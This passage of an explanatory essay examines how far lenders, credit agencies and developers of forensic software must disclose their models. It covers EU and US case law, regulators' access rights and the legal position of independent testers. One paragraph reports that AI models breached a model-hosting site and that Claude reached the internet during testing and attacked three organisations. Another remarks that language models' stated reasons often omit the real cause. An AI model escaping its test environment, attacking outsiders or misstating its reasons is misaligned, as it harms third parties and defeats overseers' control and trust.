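The auditor must also trust the replies. Ajarra and Basu offer a version that tolerates some false replies by submitting several similar pairs and taking the most common answer. In one test, the owner tried to falsify replies with a probability of 40%, and the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee holds only if the probability that each reply is false stays below one half, whatever the auditor has asked before. An owner could break that condition by falsifying every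 revealing reply or by connecting the auditor to a different model. Cryptographic proofs could help with the second problem.

They would not correct a biased pool, but a regulator could do so by drawing the pairs at random from the lender's real applications and keeping the lender from removing any. The lender would then have to accept that some replies will show where its decision boundary lies.

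## What must a company tell the person affected when it pleads a trade secret?

A regulator can insist on choosing its own test cases, but a refused applicant usually has only a letter and the right to ask for more information. If the lender replies that the rest is a trade secret, the outcome depends mainly on where the applicant lives and how heavily the lender relied on an automated score. The leading European case arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

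### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires for people subject to automated decisions. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

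The agency sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had produced the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, rejected CK's request, saying the agency had done enough. The agency had sent her nothing new since the ruling, and CK sued again.

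The Vienna court that heard this second case had to spell out what the agency owed her, and it appointed an expert. He or she listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a model treats everyone aged 30 to 39 alike

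The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation she was given. Our invented lender would give the refused applicant the inputs 30, 2 and 5, the formula, and the values 60, −30 and 15. The applicant, or any rival who obtained the letter, could then recalculate the score of 45 by hand.

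CK had good reason to want the agency's information checked. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court feared that the right to information would be useless if a company could send an incorrect account and nobody could tell. It referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

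### What the Court accepts as an explanation

The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and state their view of it. People can hardly do either without knowing the reasons for the decision.

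Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company. The Court said that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna judges could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender could give our applicant this kind of counterfactual explanation by saying that an income of €37,500 would have led to approval.

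The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list. But it objected to complex formulas, and the lender's formula has only three terms. Many applicants would understand it better than a page of general remarks about creditworthiness. The judgment does not forbid the lender to send the formula, but under the official guidelines that the Court quotes, a company need not always disclose its full algorithm.

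A lender allowed to choose its counterfactual can always mention income and never the address, as described earlier. The judgment limits this by requiring an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the system used. The lender would have to reveal that it considers how long the applicant has lived at their address, even if its counterfactual concerns income.

The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. If the agency calculated its result differently from the "equal weighting" it had described to her, it must explain the difference. The words should also rule out an explanation that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the model. An explanation is still hard to check. Although the Court confirmed that CK can verify the data about herself, it did not grant her the list of other scores, which the expert had wanted in order to test the calculation.

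### Who decides about the alleged secret

Under the second part of the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance what judges must weigh case by case.

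This takes the first decision away from the company, which has an interest in defining its secrets broadly. It also leaves a lot to the individual judge. The Vienna court had asked which items a person must receive even when a trade secret is involved, but the Court of Justice did not list them, so two judges could require different disclosures about the same formula.

That line is especially hard to draw for a simple model. A judge might regard the weights 2, −15 and 3 as a trade secret and order the lender to send three counterfactuals instead, one for each input. But as shown earlier, those counterfactuals would reveal the lender's whole rule, so the order would disclose the secret it was meant to protect. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the same compromise would reveal much less of the rule.

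The applicant may also have to argue about a document that only the judge and the company have read. For a similar problem in court cases about trade secrets, the EU's trade-secrets directive lets a judge restrict a document to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer. The Vienna court had pointed to these rules, but the Court of Justice did not say whether CK could rely on them.

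### When a score counts as a decision

The right CK used covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Credit agencies used to reply that they only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the number.

The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The agency must then provide the explanation. Disputes are now about whether the score was decisive in a given case and who has to prove it.

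In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 29 April 2025), a German regional court required the claimant to show that a particular business had turned down a particular deal, but made this fairly easy for her. She had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused, mostly without giving reasons. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, entry by entry, and believed her.

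The court presumed that the score had been decisive, because businesses that pay for scores can be expected to use them. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption. It argued that its contracts forbid customers to process the score automatically, but offered no evidence of how the banks had decided. The court also thought it very unlikely that a bank handling many small loans would look at a case again after a bad score. For much larger loans, it expected the score to be one criterion among several, so the same reasoning might not help someone refused a mortgage.

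Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, was stricter in a ruling on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. The lower court ruled in his favour after finding that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The higher court overturned that ruling because this possibility was not enough, and nobody had established that the company had actually made a decision about him based on the score.

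The Austrian position follows the wording of the law, which refers to decisions. But it disadvantages people who never learn that a decision was made. An online shop that is wary of a customer's score may not offer payment by invoice, and the customer just sees fewer payment options. In this case, the man also had to establish what a shop had done seven years earlier, although the agency and the shop were far more likely to have records.

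### The four SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four lawsuits against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. The higher regional court in Dresden had ruled partly for the claimants a year earlier. SCHUFA appealed, and the federal judges set aside the parts of those rulings that had gone against it and sent all four cases back. The court had not yet published its reasons when early reports appeared.

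*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court's reasons require SCHUFA to explain a score that decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone. SCHUFA must say how it rated each type of data about that person and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse by saying in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. This is a considerable change because, as the Bayreuth regional court (LG Bayreuth) recalls, German courts had treated both the algorithms and the weighting of the data as trade secrets since a 2014 judgment of the same federal court.

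The claimants had not been left with nothing. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them the data it held and a table of the scores it had passed on over the previous twelve months. For every score, the table gave the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data. The types were:

- basic details, including the person's gender, birth date and how many addresses they have given to businesses
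- earlier failures to pay
- recent credit activity, for example requests for a credit card over the past year
- how much credit the person is using
- how long they have had credit
- sometimes, information about where they live

The table did not show how the ratings related to each other. Suppose our lender rated the applicant's income as a medium risk, the payment history as a high risk and the address as a low one. The applicant could not tell whether the good address might make up for the missed payments unless the lender also disclosed how much each rating counts, which SCHUFA had treated as secret.

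Rijo reports that the federal court also criticised six higher regional courts by name for demanding too much proof from consumers that a score had been decisive. Even so, the Dresden court must now examine whether each score was decisive. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, concludes that the judgments bring clarity for consumers but also higher hurdles. This is compatible with Rijo's account, because the hurdles are higher than those the four claimants had faced in Dresden but lower than those in the six other courts. The claimants must also rewrite two of their requests, which the federal court found too vague.

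### The score that only the consumer sees

SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", a percentage that it gives to consumers who ask about themselves. The federal judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers this score. Their doubt follows from the 2023 ruling, because if SCHUFA sends the base score only to the person it describes, no bank draws on it and there is no decision to explain.

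LG Bayreuth had applied similar logic. It held that SCHUFA may calculate whatever scores it likes until it passes one to a customer and that score has a serious effect. But in the same judgment, the court described the scores for banks and shops as base scores that SCHUFA adjusts up or down for the industry. If so, SCHUFA could hardly explain a decisive bank score without explaining the base score.

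The exclusion would hurt people who want to act early. Someone planning to apply for a loan next year could see a poor base score and have no right to know the reasons for it until a bank has refused them. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated because SCHUFA is replacing the model they concern. She thinks they set a dangerous course for the future. The rule about who may ask, and when, will also apply to the next model.

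### Stating the score without each fact

LG Bayreuth required a different and more exact explanation. SCHUFA had to state, for every piece of data that entered a decisive score, what the score would have been without it. The judge took this idea from the passage on counterfactuals in CK's case. Such a list lets people see which facts lowered their score and try to avoid similar ones in future, whereas the formula would mean nothing to most of them.

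Applied to the refused applicant, who needs 60 points, the order would produce this list:

| Fact left out | Score without it |
|---|---|
| One of the two missed payments | 60 |
| Both missed payments | 75 |
| Five years at the address | 30 |
| Income of €30,000 | −15 |

The first two lines are very useful because they show that a single missed payment made the difference, so the applicant will look closely at whether both entries are correct. The last line is close to nonsense because it describes an applicant with no income. A missed payment either happened or did not, so a score "without" it has a clear meaning, but everyone has some income, so leaving it out forces the lender to substitute another value, such as zero or the average. The result depends on that choice, just as SHAP values depend on the baseline. The method suits a credit agency better than a lender because much of an agency's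 data records events such as defaults and credit applications.

The judge also foresaw that entries can hide one another's effects. Suppose a model deducts 20 points from anyone with at least one default. If a person has three defaults, removing any one of them would not change the score, so someone reading the list could conclude that none of them mattered. The order therefore requires SCHUFA to group entries of the same kind that have no effect individually, and to give the score without the whole group. It does not clearly cover substitutes of different kinds, such as the guarantor and the savings in an earlier example.

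The court rejected SCHUFA's trade secret plea. It saw no sign that such a list would let a third party rebuild the system. In any case, it thought SCHUFA's position depended less on its software than on the many businesses that regularly supply it with data. SCHUFA had also announced that it would give comparable information in future, which made the plea hard to maintain.

The argument about rebuilding depends on the size of the model. A reader who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can recover every weight from the table above. Leaving out the income lowers the score by 60 points, and dividing 60 by 30 gives a weight of 2. The same division gives weights of −15 and 3 for the other inputs. A single letter would therefore reveal the lender's complete formula. Conference slides by Blasek (2025) mention more than 250 criteria for SCHUFA, and one person's list would reveal only a small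 part of such a model. The court's point about the supply of data holds for models of any size, but only for a company whose advantage lies in its data.

The court awarded the claimant €3,000 in damages for the powerlessness of being subject to a calculation without knowing which facts counted for or against her. It did not find that she had lost a loan because of the missing explanation, and thought the banks might well have refused her anyway. She lost most of her other requests, including one to stop SCHUFA from scoring her purely by computer, and had to pay three-quarters of the costs.

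The German government had earlier tried to settle the matter by law. A draft from February 2024 would have required scoring companies to disclose the personal data they used, the weighting of the criteria that most influenced the score, how much can be inferred from the score, and who had received it. The draft lapsed when the parliamentary term ended, but Blasek still calls its direction unavoidable.

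### Newer rights in EU law

Whether a score was decisive matters less under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), because Article 18 applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask the lender to review the result. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because this is a directive, people rely on the national law that implements it.

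The review may help more than the explanation. LG Bayreuth found that SCHUFA let people correct their data but had no procedure for contesting the calculation itself. Our applicant could use a review to argue that the second missed payment resulted from a bank's error, or that five years at one address is long enough for someone who arrived in the country five years ago.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right for high-risk systems. They can ask the operator to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

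The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the article does not apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans but less obvious for a self-employed person who wants a business loan, because the directive protects only consumers while the AI Act covers the scoring of any individual. A phone contract like CK's is not normally a consumer loan either, so she would probably still rely on the GDPR.

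### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them, whether or not a computer made the decision. It is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that the applicant did not reach the passing score. If the lender used a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to that score and the key factors behind it.

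The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to name factors that the system actually scored. They may not leave out a principal reason, even if applicants would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But they need not say how or why a factor counted. They can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short. Our applicant might read "income" and "missed payments" and still not know that €37,500 would have been enough.

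A notice like this reveals so little that it hardly threatens trade secrets. But a lender that uses a complex model may not know its own principal reasons for a decision. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw such guidance at any time, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would still apply to decisions made by algorithm.

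California makes it easier for companies to withhold trade secrets. The state adopted rules on automated decision-making in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can ask how the technology processed their data to produce its output in a significant decision, such as one about a job or a home. Unlike CK's credit agency, the business may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first submitting them to a court or an authority. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so many loan decisions fall outside the rules.

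| Law | When it applies | What the person can learn | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, including decisive scores | The procedure and principles actually applied | An authority or court decides case by case |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Any automated processing in a consumer credit assessment | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The article contains no exception |
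| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Other laws may create exceptions |
| US Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | The rule contains no exception |
| California's rules | Significant decisions in which technology largely replaces people | How the technology processed the person's data | The business may leave them out |

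The American duty is the easiest to use, because every refused applicant gets reasons or an offer of reasons without having to prove anything. The European rights are meant to give people more information, but those who invoked them had to go to court to find out how much companies had to tell them.

### Do these rights help anyone?

CK's experience supports both sides. Without a right to information, she would not have discovered that the agency's account of her finances contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, which is the kind of fault an explanation ought to expose. But the Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the first court found in her favour, and it still left the Vienna judges to decide what she would receive. Few people would fight that long over €10 a month. Later applicants may benefit most, if companies now write better letters to avoid similar cases.

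Górski doubts that better technical letters would help much. He argues in an August 2026 paper that methods such as SHAP and LIME grew out of developers' needs, and that passing their output to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction": the company complies on paper, but the consumer learns nothing useful. He reports that lawyers who saw such output in earlier experiments were unsure how to interpret it. Those experiments involved tax cases and also legal texts with highlighted passages, so they are indirect evidence about people reading a refusal letter.

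Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead. His idea rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but must set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that leads from one to the other, and cannot simply write that an expert said so. He thinks a bank that uses a credit score should meet a similar standard, and he reads the existing right to an explanation broadly enough to require this already.

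From an explanation of the lender's address rule, an applicant learns that each year at the address is worth three points. A justification could add why the lender thinks address history has anything to do with repaying a loan. In the Bayreuth case, SCHUFA said it counted previous addresses because people who move often are harder for creditors to reach and miss more payments. The claimant did not dispute this, and the court accepted it. A recent immigrant who knew only about the points would have no reasoning to challenge. If the lender also gave them SCHUFA's reason, they could answer that they had moved once, to enter the country, and had been easy to reach ever since.

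But a company can write a persuasive justification for almost any refusal. The lender could justify refusing our applicant by citing only their low income, even if their address was the real reason. Górski suggests that language models, supported by logical rules, could write these texts. Language models often leave the real cause out of their stated reasons, so this would make the problem worse unless somebody checked each text against the model that made the decision. He also mentions an American case in which courts accepted a secret program for predicting reoffending because the decision had a separate rationale, so a good justification can become an argument for keeping the model hidden.

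The Court of Justice's standard offers some protection here, because a company must describe what it "actually applied". A justification that cites income when the address was decisive would fail that test. The lender could meet both demands in a short letter that states which data it used, what change would have brought approval, and why it considers each input relevant. The applicant can dispute the reasons from their own knowledge, but they cannot establish alone whether the letter describes the model truthfully.

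## How much more may customers, regulators, courts and independent testers see?

An applicant doesn't have enough access to check whether a refusal letter describes the model truthfully. A business customer can negotiate for that access, a regulator or judge can order it, and independent testers sometimes test the system without asking permission.

### Documents, contracts and acceptance tests

A lender that bought its model from a developer may never have seen the formula. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to supply instructions for use. These cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also cover how to interpret the output and how staff can oversee the system.

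The instructions need not contain the formula. The developer must also prepare a much fuller technical file on the design, training data and tests, but only has to show it to the authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties, among others.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to customers who build systems on them, such as a lender using another company's language model. The developer must describe the model's architecture, its size, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data, but may still protect its trade secrets. The lender could not learn from this description why the model refused a particular applicant.

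Any further access has to come from the contract. A careful lender would ask for permission to run its own tests, notice before the model changes, a record of every decision, and the right to pass reasons on to applicants and regulators. Developers have reason to resist unrestricted testing, because a customer can use it to copy the model. A small lender that buys from a large developer may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

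The most useful of these rights is an acceptance test on the customer's own data. Suppose the developer promises that at most 5% of the people its model approves will default. The lender runs the model on records of 1,000 past borrowers, which the developer hasn't seen, and already knows who repaid. The model approves 600 of them, of whom 48 defaulted, or 8%. If the true default rate were 5%, a group of 600 would very rarely have that many defaults by chance.

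The lender then separates the 100 approved borrowers with less than two years at their address. Eighteen of them defaulted, compared with 30 of the other 500. The lender can now reject the model or demand a correction without having read any code. But it had given loans to all 1,000 people in the test. Nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the test can't show whether the new model wrongly refuses people like them.

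### What regulators can demand

Data protection authorities have the broadest right of access on paper. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order a company to provide any information they need for their tasks, carry out audits, and enter premises and inspect equipment under national procedural rules. An authority could order our lender to hand over its formula and the scores of every applicant. The authority's staff must keep confidential information secret, even after they leave. This duty of secrecy is why the Court of Justice could have alleged trade secrets sent to an authority or court for a decision.

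The AI Act is more specific. National authorities that supervise high-risk systems get full access to the technical file and the training, validation and test data. Under Article 74(13), they can demand the source code only with a reasoned request and if two conditions are met:

- They need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

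For our lender, the authority would have to study the file and the past cases before asking for the source code. This order makes sense because a learned model's code reveals little about the rule the model has learned. But Article 74(13) mentions only source code, while another article of the Act explicitly mentions a model's weights. A developer could therefore argue that a demand for source code doesn't cover the weights, although the authority would most want to see them.

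Article 77 offers a way to submit new cases to a system, which the authorities' access to datasets doesn't normally allow. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for the documentation the Act requires. If the documentation doesn't show whether the system has violated anyone's rights, they can ask the supervising authority to organise a test of the system. A body that suspected the lender's address rule could request the paired tests and group comparisons that outsiders can't run.

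Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A refused applicant could therefore benefit from an authority's finding without seeing the evidence for it.

### The Commission and the most capable models

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. It starts by requesting documents and information. If it still can't tell whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. A developer that refuses access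 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first major use of these powers may concern security incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

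The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act reaches that far, as Stanciuc also notes. If it doesn't cover a developer's internal testing, the Commission will depend on what companies choose to disclose. In this case, both companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

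### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A regulator's demand for code can also conflict with a trade agreement. Many recent agreements forbid governments from demanding access to the source code of software owned by a company from the other country. These clauses address a real worry that a government will require foreign companies to hand over their technology to enter its market, and then pass it to local rivals.

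The scope of the clauses differs:

| Agreement | What it protects | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, sale or use | Software for critical infrastructure, contracts between companies, and orders to change code so that it complies with the law |
| US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), Article 19.16 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, sale or use | Access for a regulator or court in a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
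| EU and UK, Article 207 | Source code | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online, plus the agreement's general exceptions |

The North American exception covers a regulator that already suspects a particular lender. It is less clear whether it covers a law requiring every developer to submit its code for review before selling a credit model. Critics fear that this doubt will deter governments from passing such laws. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology at home.

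The AI Act's conditions reduce the risk of a conflict, because authorities must try everything else first and then keep the code confidential. The clauses also don't restrict most of the methods in this field, because a regulator can ask for test results, past decisions or permission to submit queries without asking for source code. A developer can't normally invoke these agreements in a national court, so its government would have to take up the dispute.

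### A sentence based partly on a secret score

Courts have several ways to examine a secret without publishing it. A judge can close a hearing to the public, or issue a protective order, which lets named people study the material for that case only. The court can punish them if they pass it on. A judge can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did for CK. Both sides can still question the evidence in a closed hearing, but if only the judge sees it, the other side can't point out what the judge has missed.

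The defendant in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) got none of these. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The report placed Loomis in the high-risk range on all three of the program's scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

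Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer but couldn't find out how much it had raised his score. An expert for the defence testified that judges didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with.

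The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis and the judge had seen the same report, and that he could challenge the scores with other evidence. But it held that a score must not be the factor that decides whether someone can live safely in the community, and it required four warnings in every report that contains one:

- The developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
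- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it may rate disproportionately many minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep checking and adjusting such programs as populations change.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be cautious but not how large an error might be, and could ignore the score, discount it a little or rely on it as before. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis could hardly disprove that. Letting the defence run the program with altered answers would have been a modest remedy. The defence could have seen how much each answer affected the score, although enough runs could also have revealed the secret weights.

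### Reading the code of a DNA program

Defendants have sometimes obtained much more when the secret program produced evidence of guilt. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court, the program was TrueAllele, which analyses samples that mix several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person did

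A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it isn't. The ratio doesn't give the probability of guilt, which also depends on the other evidence and on how the DNA got there.

Prosecutors charged Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Ordinary analysis could not interpret the DNA from a revolver the police had found, but a program called TrueAllele linked the DNA to him. The defence could read descriptions of the method and more than 30 validation studies, and could test the program online, but its expert thought the terms for studying the source code were unworkable.

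TrueAllele's inventor, Mark Perlin, argued that the code was unnecessary. It has about 170,000 lines, which at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years to read. Perlin also said that at least ten groups had developed similar software, so competitors would benefit from seeing it. His company, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection, and the two sides then argued over the terms:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
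|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand only, and the expert had to give them to the company | Inspection notes, extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Conditions | At the company's chosen time and place, with a supervisor and video recording | On a separate computer supplied by the company, with any software the inspection needed |
| Who was excluded | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Anyone with a commercial or employment interest in competing software |
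| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000 fine and liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The company later dropped the demand for the notes but kept most of the other conditions. The defence expert objected that he couldn't run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics about it. Supervision protects the secret, but it also lets the company see which parts of the code interest the other side.

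The Appellate Division ordered disclosure under a protective order. It held that a defendant challenging a new DNA program's reliability before trial can have the program's code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes if the defendant shows a particular need for them. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts.

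The court relied heavily on past errors in other forensic software. A reviewer of a New York DNA program had found that its code didn't carry out the method described in its validation studies, and New Jersey's own review of a breathalyser had exposed errors too. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs supporting the ruling contained incorrect information about its software. The New York example alone shows that someone who reads only the published method can't know whether the program follows it.

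Three weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) quoted the New Jersey ruling and ordered Cybergenetics to produce its code, again under a protective order. Such orders were unusual. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that, by the company's count, defence teams had failed 20 times in recent years to get the code.

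### Testing the program instead

In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit took a different view of the same program in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. The case concerned DNA on a gun that police had found in Anderson's home. TrueAllele had reported that a match with Anderson was 11.5 trillion times more probable than coincidence.

Perlin writes in the Forensic Magazine column *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the judges would not allow "a fishing expedition" through the source code because the defence could have tested the program instead. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program identifies them. The defence had the software, the data and a computer, but ran no tests of its own. Perlin has an obvious interest in the case, but the National Law Review also reports that the court found the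 existing independent testing sufficient.

This argument is stronger for DNA than for most decisions about people, because the tester knows the correct answer for a prepared mixture. Nobody could check Loomis's risk score this way, since no one knew whether he would reoffend. Testing also shows how the whole program behaves, which is hard to work out from 170,000 lines of code.

But tests can miss a rare fault or one introduced by a new version. In Pickett's case, the campaign group Upturn pointed out that the version used was newer than every validation study the company had cited. Some of the numbers in Anderson's case were also far too extreme to test directly. Cybergenetics reported that only one person in 146 trillion would match as strongly. Because *n* tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*, confirming this by counting would take some 440 trillion comparisons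 without a false match. The figure must therefore rest partly on statistical assumptions, which the defence should be able to examine.

Perlin also ran five publicly available programs on the same data. All five linked Anderson to the gun, but their ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. Their agreement is good evidence for the link, but the wide range makes the results much weaker evidence for any exact number a jury might hear.

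Anderson does not overturn the New Jersey ruling, which concerns state courts. Because Anderson dealt with whether the evidence was reliable enough to use, federal judges can probably still order disclosure when a defendant shows a specific reason to doubt the code. Unexplained test results would be such a reason, and the reviewer could use them to decide where to look.

### Testing without permission

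A tester who has no access agreement with the operator and no court order still has to consider the operator's terms of service, which often forbid false accounts, automated queries or attempts to work out how the system functions. The operator can close the tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract even if the tester has committed no crime.

Independent testers in the United States now face less criminal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. In 2020, a federal court in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination would not break this law merely by breaching the sites' terms. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a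 computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

Testers still risk contract claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that hiQ, which had collected public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the computer-misuse law, but later that year a lower court held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes knowingly unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive.

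Trade-secret law is, in principle, more permissive toward testers. The EU directive lets people study and test a lawfully obtained product, and US federal law similarly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. But a developer's licence or valid terms of service can remove the EU permission. The directive separately protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to serve the general public interest, which could cover a tester who exposes unlawful discrimination.

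The number of queries can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that this could be a misappropriation of trade secrets even though anyone could look up a single quote. A few hundred paired tests are very different from copying a whole database, but the court did not set a number of queries that separates the two.

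### Protection for good-faith research

Operators have serious reasons for these limits. They can't easily tell an auditor's bot from one run by an attacker or someone copying the system, and publishing a way to defeat a safeguard can help criminals before the operator has fixed the weakness. Research can also collect data about people who never agreed to take part. Facebook cited privacy in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw.

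Facebook also pointed to its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The case shows why testers object to asking permission first. The company can then decide who may examine it, and if it knows about a test, it can treat the tester's cases differently.

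In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies adopt two "safe harbours". Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension, and independent reviewers would decide who qualifies so that a company couldn't exclude its critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

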